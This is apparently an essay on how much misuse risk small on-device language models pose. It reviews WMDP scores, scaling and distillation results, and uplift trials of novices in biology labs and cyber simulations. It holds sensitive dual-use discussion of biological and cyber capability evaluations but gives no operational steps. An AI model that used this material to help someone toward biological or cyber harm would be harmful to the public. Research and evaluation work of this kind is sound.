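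Google, Apple and Microsoft have since moved on to newer phone and laptop models. Gemma 3 4B, from 2025, is one generation older than the model Google now uses in phones. Bojie Li found that the factual knowledge of models of a given size has hardly grown over time, so a biology score in the sixties is a reasonable guess for a current four-billion-parameter model. A newer model that can reason through the options before answering may do better.

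### What a larger model adds

Comparing models from one maker and one generation is the cleanest way to isolate the effect of size. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* gives scores for eight sizes of Alibaba's 2024 Qwen1.5 family, all tested in the same way.

| Qwen1.5 model (billions of parameters) | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43.1 | 31.5 |
| 1.8 | 45.2 | 34.9 |
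| 4 | 59.1 | 37.9 |
| 7 | 62.1 | 42.3 |
| 14 | 68.7 | 46.7 |
| 32 | 76.2 | 49.6 |
| 72 | 77.1 | 50.9 |
| 110 | 78.3 | 54.6 |

A straight line fitted to these scores rises by about 5 points in biology and 3 points in cyber with each doubling of model size. But the biology scores rise unevenly, by 14 points between 1.8 and 4 billion parameters and by only 2 points between 32 and 110 billion. The 4-billion-parameter model already scores 34 points above chance in biology, almost two-thirds of the 110-billion-parameter model's 53. In cyber it scores 13 points above chance, less than half of the larger model's 30.

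This may be compatible with the finding that small models lack rare facts, because WMDP probably doesn't ask about very rare ones. On Bojie Li's questions, models of two to four billion parameters correctly answered most of those in the second tier of obscurity and less than half of those in the third. A corrected WMDP biology score of about 50% falls between the two. The comparison is rough, because recognising an answer is easier than producing one, but it suggests that a small model can know half the answers on WMDP and still lack nearly all the facts in the most obscure tiers. The remaining dispute is over how obscure a fact has to be before it makes a difference to misuse.

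Scores at a given size have also risen over time. Llama 2 7B scored 55.0% in biology, and its successor, Llama 3 8B Instruct, scored 72.9%. At 5 points per doubling, that is roughly the gain expected from making a model ten times larger. Supporters of the second view could fairly conclude that the limits of small models in one year are a poor guide to their limits in the next.

The improvement may come mostly from longer training. O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, far fewer than makers of commercial models use, and it scored 52.8%. OLMo 2 7B, which is about the same size but was trained on much more text, scored 67.3% before its training as an assistant. Longer training exposes a model to each fact more times, so it can fill capacity that would otherwise go unused. These gains should shrink as the capacity fills up. The scores of later models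 are consistent with that but too few to settle it. Llama 3.1 8B did no better than Llama 3 8B Instruct, and neither Llama 3.2 3B nor Gemma 3 4B matched the older Phi-3-mini.

Extra training on biomedical text has made little difference to scores. OpenBioLLM 8B, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted for biomedicine, scored 69.0%, compared with 72.9% for Meta's general-purpose version. BioMistral 7B scored 64.9%, compared with 63.0% for the first general-purpose assistant version of Mistral 7B. *SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025) likewise found that science-specialised models did worse than general ones on scientific knowledge, but its general models included newer systems such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so specialised training may not explain the gap. Most biomedical text may also have little to do with the topics in WMDP.

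Training on code doesn't guarantee a good cyber score. Two coding models with three billion parameters each, Granite 3B Code and Stable Code 3B, scored 29.2% and 32.1%, not far above chance.

Cyber scores may depend more on skill than biology scores do. Between Qwen1.5 32B and Qwen3 32B, the biology score rose by 5 points and the cyber score by more than 10. These figures come from different studies, but they are consistent with newer models being better at interpreting code and no better at storing facts. If so, small models could improve considerably in cyber without being able to store more knowledge.

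### How much help a score in the sixties implies

A person with a practical aim needs the right facts for one job, and a model's average score over a thousand questions is a poor guide to whether it has them. Suppose a watch repair depends on ten obscure facts and the repairer has no other source of information. A model with a 52% chance of knowing each fact, the corrected figure for Gemma 3 4B Instruct, has about a 0.1% chance of knowing all ten. At gpt-oss-120b's 82%, the chance is about 13%, so a moderate gap in test scores makes the larger model about a hundred times more likely to know everything the repairer needs.

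The calculation underestimates small models in one respect, because a model that knows one fact about a watch probably knows others, and a repairer can look up whatever is missing. But it overestimates them in another, because a small model often gives a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. A repairer who can't tell the two apart has to check all ten facts, so the model saves little work.

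Developers' published results for their own models raise similar doubts about what WMDP scores mean in practice. Meta tested Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model for programming, before releasing it for anyone to download. It scored 78.1% on WMDP's biology questions and roughly matched human experts on three tests of practical knowledge and troubleshooting in molecular biology, virology and work with human pathogens. The model scored between 24% and 33% on those three tests, and the experts scored between 22% and 33%.

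This counts against the view that a high WMDP score means nothing, since the model is only eight times larger than a four-billion-parameter one. Yet Meta's figures also show that models with nearly the same WMDP score can differ in practical ability. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b scored 86.4% and 86.3% on WMDP's biology questions, but 27.3% and 40.7% on the virology troubleshooting test. Each virology score has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the true gap could be smaller. In cyber, too, the model with the highest WMDP score solved the fewest of 40 hacking-competition challenges.

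Meta concluded that Code World Model was safe to release because it was no more capable in these areas than open models already available. This comparison is a sensible way to estimate how much harm one more release would add, but it can't show that the existing models are harmless. Almost any phone-sized model would also pass, since much larger models are free to download. Supporters of the second view want makers to also ask how much a model helps compared with having no model at all.

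WMDP scores justify asking that question about models with three or four billion parameters. Such models could well qualify for fuller testing under Li and colleagues' proposed threshold scheme. The scores don't establish that anyone could use these models to cause harm.

### Shrinking models and consumer hardware

Supporters of the second view often cite two studies of general ability. In one, the RAND study, Puri found that the model size needed for a given average score fell tenfold in a year. If the size needed to hold dangerous knowledge fell at the same rate, the dangerous knowledge in today's 30-billion-parameter models would fit in a phone within about a year.

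For each date, Puri took all the models that beat a given score and used the size that a quarter of them fell below, so the trend is not based on a few exceptional models. He found similar trends when he analyzed each of the six tests separately.

But most of those tests require little specialist knowledge. One checks whether a model follows instructions, another contains competition mathematics, and two contain reasoning puzzles, some based on long stories. The remaining two, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, cover science and other academic subjects, but reasoning helps there too. Bojie Li found that models of a fixed size improved steadily on the hardest part of GPQA but almost not at all on factual questions. The size needed to reach Puri's average could therefore have fallen tenfold without any fall in the size needed to store rare facts.

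This objection applies less to Puri's case for changing the rules on AI. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to decide which models pose a systemic risk. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a four-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, or about a fortieth of the threshold. A rule based on training operations alone won't flag such a model, whatever knowledge it contains.

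In the other study, from August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the best models overall with the best open models that fit on one high-end gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090. The open models matched what the best models had achieved 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any new capability is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

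Somala and Emberson used GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Artificial Analysis's general index and LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. None of them measures knowledge of rare facts separately. Somala and Emberson also warn that makers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer than the scores suggest.

More recent estimates cover open models of any size, including ones far too large to run on a gaming graphics card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their average lag at four months as of May 2026, and their lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months as of October.

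A desktop graphics card also has much more memory for a model than a phone does. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB, whereas an app on a recent iPhone can use about 6 GB. At the same number of bits per parameter, the card can hold a model about five times as large, which could store about five times as many facts.

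## The view that reasoning skills matter more than stored facts

People who hold the third view mostly accept that small models lack rare facts, but they don't find this very reassuring. Anyone with a search engine can find the service sheet for an old watch. Far fewer people can work out from it why the watch has stopped, and a model that can do so is useful even if it has never seen the sheet. The argument has four steps:

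1. Skills compress well, so a phone-sized model can reason nearly as well as a much larger one.
2. The facts it lacks are mostly available elsewhere, and the user can find them and paste them in.
3. Serious misuse is a long job in which many steps have to go right.
4. Skill is therefore scarcer than facts, and small models can supply it.

People who think rare facts are the barrier deny step 2. The details that matter may be scattered across many papers, and it is hard to search for something without knowing it exists. People who emphasise hands-on skill and materials can accept the first three steps but deny the fourth, because they think most attempts would fail during lab work, where a model is little help. People who rely on WMDP scores can accept every step, but they don't need the argument if small models already know enough to be a concern.

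Step 3 relies on the fact that small gains in reliability make a large difference to long jobs. Suppose that restoring a clock takes twenty steps and a model's advice on each is right 95% of the time. The chance that all twenty go right is about 36%. It rises to about 82% if the advice on each step is right 99% of the time, and to about 60% if the advice stays at 95% but the model or its user corrects half of the mistakes. These numbers are only illustrative, because real steps are neither independent nor equally hard.

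### Why skills take up less room than facts

A table of the products of all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, at up to 20 bits each, would take about 16 million bits, or 8 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. Long multiplication fits in a few lines of code and also works for numbers that aren't in the table. No comparable method generates the lift angles of old watches, so a model has to store each one.

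Bojie Li divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures and those that handle language. Better training can shrink the last two groups, but the first must stay large enough to hold the information in the facts. This is a simplification, since a single parameter may well do all three jobs. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose much the same division. They suggest that reasoning about problems with checkable answers compresses into a small reusable core, while general knowledge needs many parameters because it has to cover many separate facts and situations.

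Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for this difference in the text that models learn from. They gave two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions each, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as the slope of a line through two points. For each answer, they scored 5 million pretraining documents by influence, an estimate of how much more or less probable the answer would be if the document had counted for more in training. Measuring this exactly would mean retraining the model without each document, which would take far too much computation to do millions of times, so they used a mathematical approximation.

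The factual answers depended on particular documents. For 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model, and 30% with the larger, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents. For the mathematical questions, the figures were about 7% and zero. Yet for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents in the sample that stated intermediate results but hadn't ranked highly. For the slope questions, the top documents often included code or textbook passages that showed how to calculate a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whereas the documents that influenced one factual answer mostly didn't influence other factual answers.

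If this holds more widely, data filtering works much less well against the risk from reasoning skills than against the risk from rare facts. Reasoning ability comes from a great many documents that each contribute a little, and most of them are ordinary mathematics and code.

But the study covers only three easy kinds of mathematics and a small sample of the pretraining text, and its smaller model is already at the upper end of what fits on a phone. Documents that helped with one kind of problem, such as slopes, also seldom helped with another, such as arithmetic. The study therefore doesn't show that skill at mathematics would turn into skill at planning laboratory work.

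*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) gives this view a little support. It describes training models on abstract, structured data before any ordinary text, which improved what they later learned from language, code and mathematics. The abstract data contain no facts about the world, so a model can apparently pick up some generally useful skill without them.

### The Densing Law

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how quickly models are improving for their size. They define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same test scores. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

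They needed two fitted curves to convert a score into an effective size. For the first, they trained small reference models of 5 million to 800 million parameters on varying amounts of text and measured how well each predicted worked solutions to the test questions. The prediction error *L* followed the formula

*L* = *aN*⁻ᵅ + *bD*⁻ᵝ

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Most of these models were too small to do better than guessing on the tests themselves. Xiao and colleagues therefore used larger, well-trained models to fit a second, S-shaped curve that relates prediction error to test score. Working backwards through both curves, with *D* fixed at a trillion tokens, gives the effective size for any score.

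Among 29 open models, the first Llama models from early 2023 had densities below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The record density doubled roughly every 95 days. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University. At that rate, the model size needed for a given score falls about elevenfold in a year, close to the tenfold fall Puri found with different tests.

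Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth to more and better training data. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. So part of the apparent compression is small models getting closer to the limit of what they can learn, which can't continue indefinitely.

The Densing Law rests on five tests: MMLU, which covers academic subjects; BBH, which consists largely of logic problems; a set of mathematics problems; and two sets of short programming tasks. Only MMLU is mainly about knowledge. When Xiao and colleagues used MMLU alone, density grew about as fast as it did on all five tests together, even though Li found almost no improvement over time in the recall of obscure facts. This is probably because MMLU is multiple-choice and tests textbook knowledge, which appears many times in training data. The Densing Law thus seems to cover common knowledge as well as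 skills, but not obscure facts.

Benjamin and Lawrence call the Densing Law paper "very suspect" without saying why, and point out that it was never meant to cover factual recall. One weakness is that the trend follows the best model at each date rather than a typical one. Another is that, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, some developers may have trained on material resembling the tests. The trend's agreement with Puri's estimate makes it unlikely to be entirely an artefact, but both estimates rely on public tests that developers can optimise for.

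Another of their results counts against the third view, because it shows that shrinking a model doesn't automatically preserve its skills. They compared several models with the larger models they were pruned or distilled from, and only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its original. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, both small enough for a phone, were less dense than Llama 3.1 8B. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the compressed models hadn't been trained for long enough.

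### How well small models learn to reason

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that writes out long chains of reasoning, along with much smaller models distilled from it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the large model solved 79.8% of problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American contest for school students, and 97.3% on MATH-500, a broader and easier set. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists scores of 28.9% on AIME and 83.9% on MATH-500 for the distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 55.5% and 92.8% for the one with 7 billion.

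These scores held up when other researchers repeated the tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) gives 28.7% and 52.3% for the two students on AIME, with error margins of about 5 and 6 points. Distillation more than doubled the smaller student's score without adding any parameters. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B Instruct, an assistant built on the same base model without DeepSeek's distillation, scored 12.0%.

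The ability to answer science questions transferred less well. *Thinking with DistilQwen* (2025) reports that two other distilled models with 7 billion parameters, OpenThinker-7B and DistilQwen2.5-7B-R1, scored 83.0% and 88.4% on MATH-500 but only about 42% and 43% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Guessing gives 25% on GPQA Diamond, and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper predicts that web access would raise that score substantially, which suggests that missing facts limited even a model of that size.

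Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that very small models can learn less well from stronger teachers than from weaker ones. They trained ten models of different sizes on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One training set contained long, reflective solutions by a reasoning model, and the other contained short solutions by an ordinary model of the same size. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests after each kind of training.

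| Student | After long solutions | After short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Training on long solutions from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 lowered the Qwen 3B student's score to 33.5. Its best score, 45.9, came from training on one long solution for every four short ones. The effect of teacher size depended on the size of the student. Qwen2.5 0.5B learned more from a 3-billion-parameter teacher than from a 72-billion-parameter one, the 3B student did about equally well with either, and the 7B student scored 6.6 points higher with the larger one.

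Small models that specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with long solutions. Li, Yue and colleagues therefore conjecture that small student models struggle because they know too little about the subject. If they are right, skill and knowledge are less separable than the third view requires. A model may need to know a fair amount of biology before it can learn to reason about it, even if it can look up the details afterwards.

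The benefit of distillation also depends on the amount of training data. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, used up to 939,000 examples of instructions and responses. When teacher and student trained on the same examples, distillation helped only if there were few of them. With the full set, an 8-billion-parameter student did no better than it did without a teacher. A stronger teacher, trained on other data, raised the student's average score by about 4 points even with the full set. Strong teachers can therefore help small students, but this student was larger than those that struggled with long solutions.

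The best small models of 2026 leave little doubt that three billion parameters are enough for difficult mathematics. VibeThinker-3B comes from the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo. Xu and colleagues trained it on several solutions to each problem, written by stronger models, and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general model from the recruitment company Boss Zhipin. The table gives percentage scores for these and other models. Nanbeige's developers reported its scores, and Xu and colleagues reported the rest.

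| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 41.0 | 28.7 | 29.1 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| Nanbeige4.1-3B | 3 billion | 87.4 (first paper only) | 53.4 | 76.9 | 83.8 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 93.2 | 75.6 | 81.9 | 80.1 |
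| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 91.9 |

IMO-AnswerBench contains 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. VibeThinker roughly matches DeepSeek V3.2 on both, though it has less than a two-hundredth as many parameters. The large models in the table are no longer the strongest available, but DeepSeek V3.2 is well ahead of the original R1.

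Small models often do well on public tests because their training data included similar questions. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues also entered VibeThinker in eight programming contests held in April and May 2026. It passed on 123 of 128 first attempts, slightly more than GPT-5.2 and well above the 111 for Claude Opus 4.6. Because the problems were new, memorised answers can't explain this result. But the ranking also shows that such contests test a narrow range of skills, and Xu and colleagues don't suggest that their model rivals these systems in general.

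They attribute VibeThinker's weaker GPQA score to a lack of stored knowledge, and a further experiment supports this. The model attempted each problem 32 times, picked out five important claims from each attempt and tried to refute them, then favoured the answers whose claims survived. This removed about half of its errors on AIME 2026 but less than a tenth of those on GPQA Diamond.

Nanbeige4.1-3B is evidence against this explanation, because it has the same number of parameters as VibeThinker and scored 83.8% on GPQA, above DeepSeek V3.2. The two papers probably used the same questions, since both report 65.8% for an earlier Qwen model. Perhaps most of the facts in GPQA are common enough for a small model to store, and VibeThinker, which Xu and colleagues built on a model for programming, was trained on less science. Nanbeige's training may also have included questions much like those in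 the test. Either way, a GPQA score is poor evidence of how many rare facts a model stores.

Step 1 is therefore convincing for problems whose answers a computer can check. VibeThinker's reinforcement learning depended on a program that compared its mathematical answers with the correct ones and ran its code against test cases. Much work in computer security allows similar checks, but a plan for laboratory work usually has to be tried before anyone knows whether it is any good, so developers can't train reasoning about laboratory work in the same way.

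Long reasoning is also slow on a phone. At 20 tokens a second, a 60,000-token answer takes 50 minutes, and 32 such attempts take more than a day. That delay wouldn't deter someone patient, and a desktop computer would be much faster.

### Troubleshooting tests in biology

If reasoning matters more than stored facts, then among models with equal knowledge, the better reasoners should do better on practical problems. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) compares two of Amazon's large models on tests of knowledge and of practical problem-solving. In ProtocolQA, part of the LAB-Bench collection of biology tests, models read a published laboratory procedure with a deliberately inserted error and choose the correction that would fix it. In BioLP-Bench, models also look for mistakes in procedures, but they write their own answers, which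 another model grades.

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82% | 84% |
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% |
| BioLP-Bench | 10% | 23% |

Nova Premier barely improved on its predecessor, Nova Pro, at recognising facts but did much better at finding mistakes. The exact gaps are uncertain because the tests are small. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so Premier got only about 15 more right, and the 800 items in BioLP-Bench come from just 11 procedures. Krishna and colleagues found the opposite pattern in cybersecurity, where Premier scored higher than Pro on knowledge questions but solved no more hacking challenges, though its safety training and filters may have limited its performance.

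Meta's results for Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b also fit the third view. The two models scored about the same on WMDP's biology questions, but gpt-oss-120b did much better on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures virology troubleshooting. Maverick is much larger, so it should hold more rare facts, but OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to reason at length before it answers, and Maverick had no such training. The margins of error are wide, but this is about as close as the published scores come to the comparison needed to test the third view.

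A troubleshooting question can still test knowledge of rare facts. Suppose someone inserts two errors into a watch-repair manual: an instruction to close the case before fitting the movement, and the wrong grade of oil for a pivot. Anyone who thinks about the first error will notice it, but only someone who knows the right oil will notice the second. A model's overall score on such a test doesn't show which kind of error it missed.

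Nova Premier's gains could still reflect better recall. Premier and Pro both scored 82% to 84% on WMDP, close to the best published results, so the test had little room left to show a difference in knowledge. Premier might know many more obscure details than Pro and gain only two points. Researchers could test this by giving both models the relevant reference material with each question and checking whether the gap closes, which would mean that missing facts had caused it.

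If these tests mostly measure reasoning, a phone-sized model with VibeThinker's abilities and some background in biology could come close to much larger models, but it will fall well short, however long it reasons, if they mostly measure recall of obscure details. The comparison between Maverick and gpt-oss-120b favours reasoning, but both models can store far more facts than a phone-sized one. It shows that reasoning helps a model that already has a lot of knowledge, which isn't quite the third view.

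### Confident errors and how to catch them

The main objection to the third view is that a model that reasons well from wrong facts will be persuasively wrong. Suppose a small model advises someone who is testing an old watch. It doesn't know the lift angle, so it assumes 52 degrees, a common value, when the true figure is 44. The timing machine then shows the balance wheel swinging through 280 degrees, which is healthy. The true swing is only about 237 degrees, and the watch probably needs a service. The model's reasoning is sound, so rereading it won't reveal the mistake.

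Small models are especially prone to this because many of them guess when they lack the answer. When Benjamin and Lawrence rescored Li's factual questions, deducting a full mark for each wrong answer, models under one billion parameters averaged about −0.39, or roughly 39 more wrong answers than right ones per hundred questions. Models with more than 500 billion parameters averaged about 0.51.

Supporters of the third view reply that knowing when to look something up is a skill that training can improve. Their best example is Nanbeige4.1-3B. Yang and colleagues gave it and its predecessor the same web search tools and tested them on GAIA, a set of questions that require finding and combining information. The predecessor scored 19.4% and the new model 69.9%. Qwen3-32B, which is ten times the size but lacked the same training in search, scored 30.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test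 across many subjects, search raised the new model's score from 12.6% to 22.3%, still well below the 40.8% that the much larger DeepSeek V3.2 scored with tools.

How often models guess also varies among models of similar size. Llama 3.2 3B declined most of Li's harder questions, whereas Gemma 3 4B answered almost all of them. Training choices probably explain much of this difference, so another developer could train a small model to say more often that it doesn't know, which would make it more useful to both honest and dishonest users.

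The other part of the reply is that people can discover errors by trying things out. A program that doesn't work usually fails within seconds, and the model can use the error message to try again, so a wrong assumption wastes little time. A laboratory experiment may take days and use up materials, and if it fails, it is often unclear which step went wrong. The third view is therefore more persuasive for software than for biology, where a beginner relying on a model that reasons well but stores few facts may not discover a mistake until long after making it.

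## The view that hands-on skill and materials limit misuse more than any model

People who hold the fourth view expect most attempts to misuse biology to fail, even by people who have read widely, because they think success depends on practice, equipment and materials. In their view, a model supplies none of these, so it matters little how many facts a small one retains or how well it reasons.

### What written instructions leave out

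Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* uses the history of weapons programmes to argue for this view. Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, writes that "protocols, however detailed, are insufficient to carry out an experiment successfully." A protocol contains only what its writers could put into words. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working alongside someone who already has it, often without either of them noticing.

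Her main example is a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that received samples and extensive protocols for a weapon from the Russian institute that had designed it. Even with professional staff and state backing, the plant took five years to produce the weapon. Scientists from the institute had to come and work alongside the staff, and adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took three further years of experiments.

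Some tacit knowledge belongs to a team rather than to any one member, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Secrecy also makes it harder for a covert group to learn. Ouagrham-Gormley writes that "a bioagent, whether designed by humans or by AI, is not a weapon". Production, storage and delivery require different skills, and a failure at any stage can end the project.

SecureBio disputes how high this barrier is. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that a beginner needs days to learn basic manual techniques under supervision (weeks without it), weeks to months to learn to run a whole procedure in the right order, and years to learn to diagnose an undocumented failure. They argue that the simplest routes to harm need mainly the easier skills, which thousands of students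 learn every year.

The two sides are partly discussing different threats. Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes from state programmes that produced weapons on an industrial scale, while SecureBio worries about people attempting something much smaller. Industrial production may require years of expert judgement that a smaller attempt does not.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also deny that the need for tacit knowledge is a safeguard. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and to past efforts to document laboratory work with viruses. They questioned three large models from 2024 about a virology procedure and judged the guidance accurate. The Norwegian case shows that one determined person can manage difficult practical work, but it involved chemistry rather than biology.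 The model conversations don't show whether a beginner could carry out the procedure in a laboratory.

The argument is much weaker for cyber misuse, because a program can run as soon as a model has written it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can work through simulated intrusions by themselves. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the large open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model for 11 of the 32 steps in one simulation, then stalled. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so real ones may be harder to attack, but that difficulty comes from the target's security, not from the manual skill an attack requires.

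### The laboratory trials

The best evidence on biology comes from experiments that measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model than with the other resources available to them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their filters for dangerous requests switched off.

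The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Hong and colleagues gave them goals but no protocols, so they had to work out the methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

The trial's main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Five of the 76 people in the internet group completed all three, and four of the 77 in the AI group. The table shows the percentage who succeeded at each task, taken from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

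| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78 | 82 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55 | 69 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18 | 16 |
| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 12 | 18 |
| Measuring RNA | 7 | 10 |
| All three core tasks | 7 | 5 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the one for growing cells comes close. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group grew cells, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks.

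When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their success rate. The trial was too small to narrow that range because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% on the core tasks. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

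The result makes a very large effect unlikely, which surprised people who study the subject. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the outcome. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%.

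*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Of the five who could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet, four succeeded within two attempts, three of them on the first. Of the five who had only the internet, three succeeded within two attempts, one of them on the first. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance, and an expert helped anyone who got stuck.

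Romero-Severson and colleagues write that in biology "skill rather than knowledge is often the primary barrier". They also saw that a model can fail when it lacks information about the room where people are working. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Supporters of the fourth view can point to the low completion rates in the larger trial, but the results for individual tasks fit their view less well. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find growing cells hard, because it takes sterile technique and the ability to tell whether cells are healthy, but more than half of the internet group managed it. The models didn't help people assemble DNA, even though that task involves a good deal of computer work before the lab work starts.

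SecureBio and RAND reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out why. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right DNA pieces, only 12 of whom succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the lab work. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 people who requested any materials, 27 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another 4 used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

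Thirty-one people had a plan that couldn't work, often after bad advice from a model, and another 17 failed despite a workable plan. Some of the 31 would probably have failed at the lab work too, so the 41% may be too high. Even so, lack of hands-on skill explains less of the failure on this task than it first appeared to.

If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, a phone-sized model that makes more mistakes should be less useful than the models in the trial. But developers can fix wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

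The trial also did not test whether the difficulty of obtaining materials limits misuse, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, the equipment and every material. Someone working in secret would have to obtain all of these, and would presumably do worse than the participants.

### Tests at a computer

Uplift is much larger when the whole task takes place on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding task each, either with or without AI.

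Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 28%, novices without it 5%, and experts without it 22%. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the participants were evidently not making full use of them.

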